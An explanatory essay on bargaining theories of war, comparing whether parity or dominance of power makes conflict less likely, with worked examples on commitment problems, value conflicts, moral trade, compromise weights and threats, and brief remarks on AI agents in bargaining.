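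Powell suggests that failing to control for holdings may partly explain the mixed statistical findings on parity.

### What the two schools can answer

The preponderance school can reply that demands don't always grow with strength. Powell discusses a model by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and David Lalman in which domestic politics fixes what each state demands. In that model, war is least likely when power is uneven, and dissatisfaction with the status quo makes no difference. This may describe many value conflicts. A group that wants a valley left wild will ask for the same thing whether it is weak or strong. If it becomes stronger, its opponents have more reason to give way, and the group does not offset this by demanding more.

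Supporters of preponderance can also argue that dominant parties usually hold a great deal already. Robert Gilpin, whom Powell cites, held that the winner of a major war imposes an order that suits its interests, and that the next such war comes when power and benefits no longer match. On this view, dominance is peaceful as long as the distribution of benefits stays close to the distribution of power.

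Organski's original argument is harder to defend, because in Powell's model war can occur even when one party is certain to win. Suppose A would certainly win but holds only half of a prize worth 1, and fighting would cost B 0.2. B's best offer is to let A have 0.6. A accepts this 60 percent of the time, which leaves B with 0.4. Otherwise A attacks and B loses 0.2. B's expected result is 0.16, which is better than the nothing it would get by surrendering the whole prize. Dominance removes the danger in Fearon's model because the stronger party makes the demand and the weaker one knows that it should give in, but in Powell's model the weaker party has to guess how little it can concede, and it may guess wrong.

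The balance-of-power school can point out that Powell's model has only two parties. With many states of similar strength, more coalitions can form to stop any one state from dominating the rest, and a two-party model cannot test this argument. But this objection doesn't cover the whole case for parity, since Wright made a similar claim about a world with just two states.

Another argument for parity applies when the parties' shares are unrelated to their strength. If A's share were equally likely to be anything from nothing to everything, the average chance of war under Powell's formula would be 17 percent at parity and 21 percent if one party were certain to win. The average is lower at parity because neither party's share can differ from its strength by more than one half, while a dominant party may hold nothing. The advantage is modest, and it disappears if strong parties generally hold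 large shares.

Powell also acknowledges that the model keeps each party's strength fixed, although many theories of war concern states that are rising or declining. In the model, a settlement also has no effect on who would win a later war. But if the disputed land contains a fortress or an oilfield, B makes A stronger by giving it up, so A may still be dissatisfied after a concession meant to bring its holdings into line with its power.

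## Shifting power and promises that cannot be kept

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, models two parties whose strength changes while they bargain, and finds that they can go to war even if they know everything about each other. This matters for parity because rivals seldom stay equal. Often one was weaker, has caught up and may pull ahead. If they fight around that time, the cause could be their equality or the change in their strength. If it is the change, two equals whose strength is steady face little risk of war.

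Powell turned to this problem partly because private information explains how wars start better than why they last. Enemies learn about each other by fighting, yet 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it grew surer of what Hitler wanted. If ignorance had been the only obstacle, better information should have led to a deal.

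### The rising party's promise

Suppose A is growing stronger relative to B. B can attack now, while its odds are good, or make a deal. To prevent the attack, A must offer B at least as much as B could win by force today. A may not be able to hand over that much at once, so it has to promise some of it for later. But by then A will be stronger and will want to renegotiate. If B expects this and attacks first, the result is a preventive war.

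Powell's condition for such a war can be built up in two steps. Let T be the total value of everything the two will divide, now and later, and let MA and MB be what each could secure by force. Let δ be the weight they give to next period's benefits compared with this period's. A cannot credibly promise to accept less than it will be able to take next period, so the most B can get peacefully is T − δ·MA(next). B therefore attacks if

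MB(now) + δ·MA(next) > T

In words, war comes when the amount B could take now and the amount A could take later add up to more than there is to share. Subtracting MA(now) from both sides gives Powell's version:

δ·MA(next) − MA(now) > T − [MA(now) + MB(now)]

The left side is the growth in A's power, and the right side is what the two would save by not fighting.

Suppose A and B will divide a prize worth 1 this year and another worth 1 next year, and value both years equally. The winner of a war takes both prizes, and fighting costs almost nothing. A's chance of winning is 0.2 this year and will be 0.5 next year. B can expect 1.6 by attacking now. If B waits, A can give it all of this year's prize, but next year A will insist on 0.5. B gets at most 1.5 by waiting, so it attacks.

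If A's chance of winning is going to rise from 0.5 to 0.9 instead, B expects only 1 from an attack. A can prevent war by handing over this year's prize, which leaves B with 1.1 in total. A can compensate B for this larger rise because it could already win half of this year's prize by force, rather than a fifth, and so has more to give up.

In general, B attacks if A's later chance of winning is more than twice its present chance. If a war would destroy a fraction d of both prizes, B attacks only if A's later chance is more than twice its present chance plus 2d/(1 − d).

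| A's chance of winning now | B attacks if next year's chance is above (fighting almost free) | B attacks if next year's chance is above (fighting destroys 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | Never attacks | Never attacks |

In this example, the danger of war comes while B is still well ahead. Once the two are equal, no further rise by A can start a war. This complicates the view of the preponderance school, because B's dominance prevents war only if B expects to stay dominant.

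### Longer horizons and slower shifts

Equals avoid war in the two-year example because A can concede the first year's prize, which is half of the total. Suppose instead that there are ten yearly prizes, each worth 1, and that A's chance of winning a war will rise from 0.5 to 0.9 after the first year. B can expect 5 from attacking at once. If B waits, it gets at most 1.9, made up of 1 in the first year and 0.1 in each of the other nine. A cannot concede enough to prevent an attack, so B attacks unless war would be very destructive.

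As the horizon grows and the parties become more patient, A's initial chance of winning stops mattering. Powell shows that war is then certain if A's chance rises by more than d/(1 − d), where d is the share of the benefits that war would destroy. If war would destroy a tenth of the benefits, a rise of just over 11 percentage points is enough, whether it starts from 0.2 or 0.5.

The balance of strength still matters indirectly, because the same proportional growth changes the odds of winning most when the parties are close in strength. If A's chance of winning equals its share of their combined strength, doubling its strength adds 17 points when it starts level with B, 8 points when it starts with a tenth of B's strength, and 4 points when it starts with ten times B's strength. If fighting causes a loss of one tenth, only the doubling from parity would bring war. However, if fights between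 equals are also the most destructive, as in Tullock's contest, A must grow more to cause a war from parity, and this advantage of inequality largely disappears.

Powell's condition compares one period with the next, so it seems to require a sudden jump in strength. Krainin (2015) shows that slow but persistent shifts can also cause preventive war. Suppose A's chance of winning rises by one percentage point a year for 40 years, from 0.3 to 0.7, and war would destroy a tenth of everything. Each year's rise is far below the 11 points that Powell's condition requires. But B could expect to gain 63 percent of everything by fighting today, and in 40 years A could expect to gain 63 percent of everything from then on. If both parties discount the future by 1 percent a year, A's future claim is worth 42 percent of today's total. The two claims then add up to 105 percent, so no peaceful arrangement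 can satisfy both. If they discount the future by 2 percent a year, the claims never add up to more than 93 percent, and this reason for war disappears.

Krainin also finds that a shift in power may cause war only after some delay. B may do best to enjoy a few more years of peace, then attack before it loses its advantage. These results connect Powell's argument with power transition theory, which grew out of Organski's work and emphasises long-term changes in strength. If a challenger and a leading state fight when they are nearly equal, it may be because one of them foresees how the balance of power will change.

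A rising state can provoke an attack without overtaking its rival. Levy notes that even a limited shift in power can weaken the stronger state's bargaining position enough to trigger military action. *Putin's Preventive War* argues that Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine fits the logic of preventive war, although Ukraine was much weaker than Russia. The paper's earlier examples include China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1956. Such cases are hard to judge because leaders who want a war for other reasons may cite fear of losing power as a pretext, as Slantchev warns.

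Many shifts in power happen peacefully. In *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?*, Lee (2006) examines twelve shifts among great powers between 1860 and 1945 and argues that the declining state's military strategy determines whether they lead to war. War is likely if that state plans a war of manoeuvre, while a state that plans a war of attrition accepts the shift. This fits Powell's condition if manoeuvre promises a quicker victory with fewer losses, though twelve cases are too few to rule out many other explanations.

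The rising party may also be able to choose whether to rise. Monteiro's *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* summarises a model he built with Alexandre Debs, in which most large and rapid shifts come from military investment rather than economic growth. If B could see such an investment perfectly, it would attack before the weapons were ready. A would expect this and not invest, so there would be no war. Preventive war therefore requires some uncertainty about what A is doing. Private information and commitment problems can combine to cause war, and people deciding whether to halt the growth of an AI system's capabilities could face both.

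### The advantage of striking first

A party can also lose strength by waiting. If attacking first is an advantage, a party that keeps talking gives its opponent the chance to attack first. Powell treats this as a rapid shift in power, although neither side's forces have changed. According to Levy, a state that attacks pre-emptively does not want war but thinks it has no choice, while a state that attacks preventively wants war now to avoid the risk of a worse one later.

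Suppose striking first doubles a party's effective force. A party facing an equal wins two times in three if it attacks first and one time in three if it is attacked, a difference of 0.33. If A is ten times as strong as B, A's chance of winning is 0.95 if A attacks first and 0.83 if B does, a difference of only 0.12. As in the earlier examples of surprise attack, no division satisfies both parties if this difference is larger than their combined costs of fighting.

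| Strength, A to B | A's chance if A strikes first | A's chance if B strikes first | Difference | Can a deal hold if fighting costs 0.2 in all? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | No |
| 2 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 | No |
| 4 to 1 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.22 | No |
| 10 to 1 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.12 | Yes |

Deals begin to hold when A is about 4.8 times as strong as B. This is an argument against parity itself, since the result doesn't require anyone's strength to be growing, but it does depend on a fixed cost of fighting. With the costs from Tullock's contest, a deal can hold in every row, and the difference uses up about two thirds of the cost whether or not the parties are equal.

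An advantage as large as a doubling may also be rare. Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War* points out that the benefit of striking first seldom exceeds the costs of war. Smaller advantages still narrow the bargaining range, which leaves less room for a settlement when there are other problems, such as misjudged strength.

### The cost of staying armed, and rivals at home

Peace can also fail because the parties cannot credibly promise to disarm. Most bargaining models treat war as costly but deterrence as free. Powell adds the cost of deterrence and finds that a party may prefer one decisive war to paying for defence indefinitely. President Eisenhower thought the United States could deter the Soviet Union, but he worried in a 1953 letter to his secretary of state that the cost of doing so indefinitely might push the country into war or dictatorship.

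If the parties are very patient and being ready to attack gives no advantage, at least one of them prefers war when war would destroy a smaller share of the benefits than they together spend on deterrence. Suppose they spent the same share each year as in Tullock's contest, which was half of the prize for equals and 18 percent at nine to one. At least one of the equals would then prefer a war that destroyed 30 percent of the benefits, but neither of the unequal parties would. This favours dominance, provided a war between equals would not be much more destructive than one between unequal parties.

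Powell also describes a commitment problem inside one of the parties, but this one makes settlement easier when the parties are equal than when A is much stronger. Suppose A's rulers keep four fifths of whatever A has if they stay in office and one fifth if they lose office. Their chance of staying is 50 percent after a settlement and 80 percent after winning a war, and they get nothing if A is defeated. A war would destroy a fifth of the prize. If A's chance of winning is 0.5, B can offer these rulers enough to keep the peace. As A grows stronger, war becomes less risky for its rulers, and once A's chance of winning passes 0.69, no offer is both good enough for them and better for B than war. The rulers' domestic rivals would gain from peace and could compensate them for accepting it, but cannot be trusted to do so after taking office.

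### Concessions that make the other side stronger

So far, A has grown stronger for reasons unrelated to the deal. But a settlement can itself shift power, as when the disputed land contains a fortress. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, studies this case and also mentions bargaining over an electoral system, which affects how many seats each party will have in later negotiations. Many value conflicts are similar. A group that wins control of schools or courts gets the policy it wanted and can also use those institutions in the next dispute.

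In Fearon's model, A takes a share of the territory each year, and B either accepts the new division or goes to war. Each side's chance of winning a war depends on how much territory it held the year before. If small transfers of land change the odds only slightly, there is no war, even though each concession makes later demands harder for B to resist. A takes just enough each year that B is no worse off accepting the loss than fighting over it.

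Suppose each party's chance of winning equals its share of the land, a year's delay reduces the value of a benefit by a tenth, and war would cost B as much as one year's income from the whole territory. If they start with half each, A takes 1 percent of the territory each year, and B has nothing left after 50 years. If land had no effect on strength, A would take 10 percent at once and stop there. B's fear of becoming weaker therefore makes it resist harder, but in this case it still loses everything without a war.

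This outcome depends on A's power to make the demands. The bargaining rules matter less when a party's odds of winning differ from its share of the territory. Suppose a party with 60 percent of the territory would win 77 percent of the time. It wants more than it has, and each gain adds more to its advantage than to its holdings. Fearon finds that unequal parties then move further apart until the smaller one has little or nothing. If 60 percent of the territory gives only a 55 percent chance of winning, the smaller party is the one that wants more, and concessions bring the two closer to equality. Equality is stable only where extra resources add little to a party's chances.

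Fearon's peaceful result fails if even the smallest possible concession noticeably changes the odds of winning a war. This can happen when the land comes in pieces that the parties cannot split, or when the next piece includes a mountain pass or the far bank of a river. A would like to promise not to exploit the stronger position that a concession would give it, but B knows that A would exploit it. If both care enough about the future, they fight whenever one of them would rather have a war than keep its current share.

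That happens when power is moderately unequal. In the earlier example, a side with 60 percent of the land wins 77 percent of the time. If war also deprives each side of a tenth of the value of holding all the land for ever, A prefers war to the status quo when it holds between about 55 and 90 percent. With less, its military advantage is too small to make up for that loss, and with more, it has little left to gain. In this model both schools are right about the case they favour, since rough equality and extreme inequality are both peaceful.

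Powell doubts that every small jump is dangerous. In Fearon's version, the cost of war becomes negligible compared with all future benefits as the parties grow more patient. If war always destroys a fraction d of those benefits and the party making the concession also sets the terms, the jump is dangerous only if it exceeds d/(1 − d), the same limit as for preventive war. The party that sets the terms keeps what the two save by avoiding war, so it can accept some loss of strength. If the dissatisfied party sets the terms, the other keeps none of those savings, and a jump of any size can be dangerous.

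### Who can punish a broken promise

When nobody's strength is changing, parties who deal with each other repeatedly can enforce their own agreements by threatening to retaliate, as in Fearon's 1998 model. But how much a party has to fear from retaliation depends on the balance of power.

Suppose A and B share a prize of 1 every year. Either can break the deal and seize the whole prize for one year, after which they fight every year. Fighting costs each of them 0.1 a year, and a benefit next year is worth nine tenths of the same benefit now. By breaking the deal, A gets 1 immediately and p − 0.1 in each later year. It therefore keeps its word only if B's share is no more than

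0.9 × (1 − p + 0.1)

At parity, A and B can each count on any share up to 0.54, so an equal split is self-enforcing. If A's chance of winning is 0.8, B can count on no more than 0.27. If A's chance is above 0.9, B can count on nothing, because it is then so weak that it submits instead of retaliating, as in Organski's argument. A is therefore free to change the terms after B accepts them.

Fearon notes that John Locke thought a great imbalance of power amounts to a state of war, because the weaker party is insecure and cannot know what the stronger one intends. Supporters of dominance can reply that a strong party rarely needs to break its word. If A has a 0.8 chance of winning and the deal gives B a 0.2 share, neither gains by cheating. Promises fail when they would give B much more than it could win by force, and a dominant A has no need to make such promises. Even if A does break its word,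 B may submit again rather than fight, though this is unfair to B.

This reply works as long as B can bear whatever A might demand next. If B has a minimum it will not give up, such as the 0.3 in the earlier example, it cannot trust A to respect that minimum once A's chance of winning passes 0.77. B may therefore resist early, while it still has the means to fight. The reply also assumes that A expects to stay dominant. If A sees a small rival growing, it has the motive for preventive war described above, and the rival cannot easily promise to stay small.

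An outside enforcer could remove many of these problems. In the two-year example where A's chance of winning rises from 0.2 to 0.5, B needs a total of 1.6 over both years to keep the peace. A can give B this year's prize and promise it 0.6 of the next one, but next year A could gain 0.1 by insisting on half. If a court would fine A more than 0.1 for doing so, B can believe the promise and has no reason to attack. Powell compares this to arbitration, which spares two companies the expense of a lawsuit only if the loser cannot ignore the ruling or go to court anyway.

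Without an enforcer, the parties can try to change what creates the temptation. They can limit A's growth, keep their forces far enough apart that a surprise attack gains little, or agree that neither side will control a mountain pass. Inspecting each other's military programmes, or perhaps source code in the case of AI systems, can make some promises easier to trust. But inspection alone would not prevent war in the two-year example, because B already knows exactly how strong A will be. The promise would need to be backed by a penalty that someone can still impose after A has grown.

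## Which values opponents can share

In most of the calculations so far, half of a prize is worth half as much as the whole. That assumption fits money better than values, where getting half can be nearly as good as getting everything or nearly worthless. Whether parity helps depends partly on which is true.

Two groups that want land or money for different purposes can each take some. A dispute over a rule may leave no room for compromise, because a country either has the death penalty or does not. Dividing territory also does little to settle a dispute in which one party objects to what the other does, wherever it happens. For example, people who think farm animals suffer terribly gain little from a border that leaves half the farms on the other side.

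### What half of a prize is worth

The following calculation is an illustration, not a published result. Suppose that fighting costs nothing, so any bargaining range has to come from the parties' preferences. Each values a share x of a resource at √x, which makes a quarter of it half as good as the whole. A fight is worth p to A, so A accepts a share x if √x is at least p, or in other words if x is at least p². B insists on (1 − p)² by the same reasoning. The range is therefore

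1 − p² − (1 − p)² = 2p(1 − p)

wide, which is 0.5 at parity and 0.18 when A's chance of winning is 0.9. An even fight is the biggest gamble, and parties with these preferences will give up a lot to avoid gambling.

If each side values a share x at x², half the resource is worth only a quarter as much as the whole. A will accept no less than √p of the resource, and B no less than √(1 − p). At parity each demands 0.71, for a total of 1.41, compared with 1.26 at p = 0.9. No division satisfies both unless one side is certain to win, and the demands exceed the resource by the most at parity.

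| A's chance of winning | Width of the range if shares are worth √x | Sum of the shares required if shares are worth x² | Share of the prize's value a fight must destroy before x² parties can divide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.41 | 50% |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 1.38 | 48% |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 1.26 | 38% |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 1.09 | 17% |

Parity's advantage in the √x case is smaller than it looks. The range is as wide as in Tullock's contest, and a given misjudgement of strength again reduces it by about the same proportion at parity as at nine to one.

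The two parties may also value shares differently. If A values a share x at √x and B values it at x², they can find a division both accept only while A's chance of winning is below about 62 percent. If that chance is 90 percent, A would settle for 0.81 of the total, but B would need about 0.32 and only 0.19 is left. B places little value on a small share, so it would rather take its 10 percent chance of winning everything.

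Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, describes such a gambler, someone who thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. This person would rather have a 50 percent chance of getting all the matter in the reachable universe than be guaranteed half of it. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare, since most agents can satisfy their most important concerns first and care less about each further gain. A party that always wants more resources, as some AI systems might, need not be a gambler. If it values every unit equally, the balance of power again makes no difference, as in Fearon's model.

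### When only one side can get its way

Fearon found indivisible prizes the least convincing of his three explanations of war, and Powell argues that they do not explain war at all. The parties could instead hold a lottery that gives each the same chance of winning as a war would, without the losses. The same lottery would suit the parties who value shares at x². Powell sees the remaining obstacle as a commitment problem, because the loser of the lottery may fight anyway.

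The balance of power affects how serious this obstacle is. Suppose each party would lose 0.1 by fighting and nobody can enforce the result. At parity, whoever loses the draw can expect 0.4 from a fight, so the lottery does not settle the conflict. If A has a 0.95 chance of winning both a war and the lottery, B loses 95 percent of the draws and then has no reason to fight. A would ignore the result in the other 5 percent. With an outside enforcer, equals are easier to hold to the result than A is, because a penalty of 0.4 is enough for either of them, while A requires 0.85.

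Some prizes become indivisible only because of how people think about them. Powell cites Ron Hassner, who argues that people often see sacred places as indivisible and come to see other disputed territory that way as a dispute drags on. Stacie Goddard, whom Powell also cites, argues that whether a prize seems indivisible depends on how the parties justify their claims while bargaining. If Hassner is right, a long standoff between equals could make the territory they are disputing harder to divide.

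### Sacred values

Paying one side to give way, instead of holding a lottery, can backfire. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) surveyed 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All the participants opposed compromise on the issues they were asked about. The researchers classed people as moral absolutists if they rejected any trade, however much it would benefit their own side. By this definition, 46 percent of the settlers, 54 percent of the students and about 80 percent of the refugees were moral absolutists.

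The researchers randomly assigned each participant to read one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. In one experiment, the basic version shown to settlers had Israel give up 99 percent of the West Bank. The second version added a billion dollars a year from the United States for 100 years. Instead of money, the third had the Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return, which they regard as sacred. This concession was symbolic, since Israel would not have absorbed any refugees under the basic deal either.

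Material incentives reduced anger and support for violence among people who were not absolutists, as a bargaining model would predict, but increased both among absolutists. Symbolic concessions worked better among absolutists, cutting the odds of intense support for violence among settlers to a quarter and roughly halving the odds that refugees would feel joy at hearing of a suicide attack. These concessions did not make people more confident that the deal would succeed in practice, so the gesture itself seems to have mattered.

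Earlier laboratory studies, mostly of North American students, had led some researchers to conclude that people give up supposedly sacred values if offered enough. The settlers and Palestinians had a far greater stake in the subject, but they too were responding to hypothetical deals. Atran reports in a Library of Social Science newsletter (2018) that offers of money or safety could also backfire in research with Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians.

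Leaders can think in similar terms. In 2006 Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas spokesman, told the researchers that Israel should first apologise for the Palestinians' "tragedy in 1948", after which the two sides could discuss negotiating the right of return. Isaac Ben Israel, a former Israeli general, said Israel could deal with Hamas once it recognised Israel's right to exist as a Jewish state. *Reframing Sacred Values*, by Atran and Robert Axelrod, compares leaders' responses with those of the public and looks for ways to restate such values to make a settlement possible.

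Organski's case for dominance depends on whether threats make people more determined to refuse, as payments do. Ginges and colleagues suggest that threats can have this effect, but their experiments varied only the benefits of agreeing. If they are right, an absolutist's refusal works like the fixed minimum in the earlier example, which ruled out any bargain once A was strong enough. A weak party can offer an apology or recognition as easily as a strong one, though a dominant party may see less need to.

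### Trade between moral views

Parties who disagree about right and wrong usually agree on some things, and that agreement lets them trade. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) imagines Victoria, a vegetarian who worries about animals, and Paul, who gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty. Victoria agrees to give 1 percent of her income to fight poverty if Paul stops eating meat. Each makes a small sacrifice and thinks the trade makes the world better.

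Ord also describes colleagues who plan to give $1,000 each to opposing campaigns on gun control. The donations would largely cancel out, so they instead send the $2,000 to Oxfam, which both support. This can work even if each thinks their own campaign uses money twice as well as the other's. Each would then expect the two donations together to help their own campaign only as much as $500 would alone. Each should agree as long as a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own campaign.

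Trades of this kind save the largest share of the money when the sides are equal. If two opposing donors plan to give the same amount, all the money can go to Oxfam instead. In Ord's unequal version, one donor plans to give $10,000 and the other $1,000. They can cancel $1,000 each, which sends $2,000 of the $11,000, or 18 percent, to Oxfam and leaves $9,000 for the larger donor's campaign.

A weaker party also has less to offer in trade when it wants the other to change its conduct. Suppose A and B hold land in proportion to their strength. A farms in a way that B finds cruel, and a kinder method would yield a tenth less. B can offer A land in return for using the kinder method on everything A then holds. If they start with equal shares, B has to give up about 6 percent of all the land to keep A's yield the same. If A starts with 90 percent, B has to give up everything it has. If A starts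 with more than that, B can compensate it for only part of the change. B's weakness then prevents a trade that both would have welcomed, though it doesn't cause a fight.

Moral trade remains rare. A website called Repledge planned to match opposing donations before the 2012 American presidential election and send the money to charity, but it closed before any exchange took place. Ord suspects it closed because of unresolved legal questions. Trust is a more general obstacle. Victoria can ask Paul whether he is still a vegetarian, but neither of them can be sure he would not have become one without the trade. Ord also warns that someone might start eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop.

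### How much weight each party's values get

The parties could also instruct whoever carries out their agreement, perhaps a government or an AI system, to pursue a weighted sum of their values. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi supports this. If the parties hold the same beliefs, any arrangement that cannot be improved for one party without hurting another maximises such a sum for some set of weights. The theorem does not determine the weights.

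Tomasik proposes basing a compromise on each side's chance of winning. In one of his examples, deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists want to reduce the suffering in them, even if that means eliminating habitats. Each side rates total victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so if they fight at even odds, each expects 50. If the welfarists instead removed mainly the animals the ecologists care least about, such as insects, both sides might get 60.

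Tomasik chooses among possible compromises using a rule from the mathematician John Nash, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains compared with fighting. He illustrates it with a formula in which the ecologists get 100 − w²/100 when the welfarists get w. If the ecologists have an 80 percent chance of winning, his approximate answer is 88 for them and 34 for the welfarists. The table gives exact solutions for several balances, along with the weight on the ecologists' values that would produce each result.

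| Ecologists' chance of winning | Ecologists: fight → compromise | Welfarists: fight → compromise | Weight on the ecologists' values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 → 63 | 50 → 61 | 0.45 |
| 0.8 | 80 → 89 | 20 → 33 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 90 → 95 | 10 → 22 | 0.70 |
| 0.99 | 99 → 99.6 | 1 → 6 | 0.89 |

The weights differ from the chances of winning. At parity the weight is slightly below one half only because Tomasik's formula treats the two sides differently. If the ecologists had an 80 percent chance of winning and received a weight of 0.8, the welfarists would get 12.5, less than the 20 they could expect from fighting. The stronger side's gain from compromise shrinks as its advantage grows, from 13 at parity to less than 1 at a 99 percent chance of winning. A dominant party therefore has little to lose by refusing to negotiate, unless fighting would itself harm it.

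A party's share of resources can depend on its usefulness to the other side as well as its strength. Tomasik imagines one party that wants only paperclips and is twice as powerful as another that wants only staples. They would divide resources two to one. But if the staple maker can fit paperclips inside its staples at no loss, it can demand more than a third of the resources in return. Other bargaining rules would give other divisions, and each party may prefer the rule that favours it.

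Fixed weights can be a mistake if the parties hold different beliefs. In *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017), Alice and Bob are about to share a cake that neither has seen. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90 percent sure that it will be red, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will be green. An even split gives each 20. If Alice gets the whole cake when it is red and Bob gets it when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

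This result requires weights that change. Critch and Russell show that each party's weight should be multiplied by the probability it assigned to what then happened. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake turns out to be red, the weights become nine to one in Alice's favour. Their disagreement about the cake makes a deal more attractive, whereas disagreement about who would win a war can prevent one. The method assumes that each knows what the other believes and that neither wants to change their mind. Like the loser of a lottery, the loser of this bet has a reason to break the agreement.

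### Threats against what the other side values

The weights depend on what happens if there is no agreement, so each party has a reason to make that outcome worse for the other. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended Nash's theory of bargaining to cover threats of this kind. *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) illustrates the logic with two hot-dog sellers who can pay each other. The first earns $3 per customer and the second earns $1. The beach has 200 customers and the airport has 80.

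Without a deal, both sellers go to the beach and share the customers, earning $300 and $100. They would earn the most together, $680, if the first had the beach to itself and the second went to the airport. If they agree to this and split the extra $280 equally, the first gets $440 and the second $240. *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2013) shows that all the major theories of bargaining with threats agree on this solution when side payments are possible.

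The second seller might also be able to wreck both businesses, leaving each with nothing. This would cost it $100 and the first seller $300. If both bargained from zero, they would split the $680 equally, so the second seller would gain $100 from a threat it never carries out. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* explains that each side in this kind of bargaining chooses its threat to maximise its own payoff minus the other's. Each side therefore benefits from finding threats that would hurt the other more than itself.

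In a value conflict, two parties with equal chances in a fight may still have unequal bargaining power, because a party's position weakens the more it cares about things that others can easily harm. Suppose A and B would otherwise split a prize of 1 equally, but A can damage something B cares about, such as a forest or a holy site. B would lose 0.4 from the damage, and A would lose 0.1 by causing it. If B has no similar threat, A's share rises by half the difference between these losses, to 0.65.

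These solutions assume that each side believes the other's threats and gives way. If one side misjudges the other, one of them may have to carry out a threat. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to limit the damage. In the paper's example, Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves a market. Bob can instruct his AI agent to object to Alice burning $100 as much as it objects to the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success, and Bob loses nothing if she carries out that threat.

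The researchers wrote 101 scenarios and compared four ways of making a language model respond to the substitute threat as it would to the original. Retraining the model worked much better than instructing it, as did having it translate the substitute into the original threat and answer that in a separate session. The translation method had the fewest side effects on the model's other behaviour.

The method does not change the balance of bargaining power, and it works only if Alice believes that Bob's agent really minds the burned money. Because the agent minds both outcomes equally, Alice also has no reason to choose the harmless threat over the original. Bob could make the agent less willing to give in to the original threat, but if Alice did not notice the substitute, he would be more likely to suffer the harm he was trying to avoid.

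## What wars and bargaining experiments show

For more than fifty years, researchers have compared how often equal and unequal states go to war. Powell lists the early results, which contradict one another. Siverson and Tennefoss found that an even distribution of power was more stable, while Kim and Moul found that a lopsided one was. Maoz found no significant relationship, and neither did Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman. Singer, Bremer and Stuckey found that equality was associated with peace in the nineteenth century and with war in the twentieth. Mansfield found that war was least likely when power was distributed either very evenly or very unevenly.

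These studies addressed different questions. Siverson and Tennefoss studied whether conflicts escalate once they have begun. Singer and colleagues, like Mansfield, measured how concentrated power was among the major states as a whole. That measure is a poor guide to the balance between any two of them, because a world that one state dominates may still contain many pairs of equals among the rest. Mansfield's pattern resembles Fearon's model of concessions that shift power, where the danger is greatest at moderate inequality, but that model has only two parties.

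Powell's explanation is that the studies generally ignored what each state already held. This could account even for a result that reverses from one century to the next. Suppose that in one century equal states hold equal shares of what they dispute, while states with a 90 percent chance of winning a war hold only 60 percent. The chance of war is then zero between equals and 21 percent between unequal states. In the next century, the strong states have raised their holdings to 90 percent, but equals now divide things 80 to 20. The chance of war is now 21 percent between equals and zero between unequal states, although the causes of war are the same.

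Nobody knows whether this happened, because a state's holdings are hard to measure. Powell finds that using Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman's measure for states indifferent to risk amounts to assuming that each side always holds half.

### Rivals, neighbours and large states

Daniel Geller (1993) compared only rivals, pairs of states that clash repeatedly. Among 456 disputes from 1816 to 1986, parity or a shift towards it was about twice as likely as dominance to be associated with war. This is one of the clearer results in favour of the preponderance school. But the result combines states that were equal with states that were becoming equal, and the bargaining models give different reasons to expect war in each case.

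Equal states may also fight because of something else they have in common. Gibler (2017), in *State Development, Parity, and International Conflict*, argues that new states appear in geographic clusters, as when an empire breaks up. Neighbours therefore begin at about the same time and develop under similar conditions, so they have similar strength and their relative strength changes little. If new neighbours also tend to quarrel, perhaps because they have not settled their borders, equal states will fight more often even if equality has no effect.

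Gibler tested this with several measures of the conditions under which states were founded. Controlling for any one of them removed the statistical relationship between parity and the start of militarised disputes from 1816 to 2001. In these disputes a state threatens, displays or uses force, so they range from the seizure of a fishing boat to an invasion. Gibler also found no relationship between parity and war in the same period.

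This is strong evidence against reading the older correlations as cause and effect, but weaker evidence that parity is harmless. To detect an effect of parity, researchers need pairs of states that were founded in similar conditions but differ greatly in strength. Such pairs are rare if founding conditions largely determine how strong a state is compared with its neighbours. Gibler's finding that relative strength is mostly static also means that the previous argument about preventive war applies to fewer disputes. Rapid shifts in power may be dangerous, but most disputes between states seem to arise without one.

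Size also complicates the comparison. Hegre (2008), in *Gravitating toward War*, borrows the gravity model, in which the pull between two bodies grows with their mass and falls with distance. Large states have more means and more reasons to fight, and nearby states can reach each other. Hegre argues that size and distance are more strongly related to conflict than any other factor in statistical studies of pairs of states.

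In Hegre's results, unequal pairs still appear less prone to conflict, but more power on either side raises the risk. If one of two equal neighboring states triples in strength, the pair becomes less equal, which lowers the risk, and more powerful in total, which raises it. Hegre finds that the second effect is larger. So although an unequal pair may be more peaceful than two large equals, strengthening one of two equals would not make them more peaceful. Using dominance to prevent conflict would instead require weakening one side, and the previous section gave reasons to expect that side to resist while it still can.

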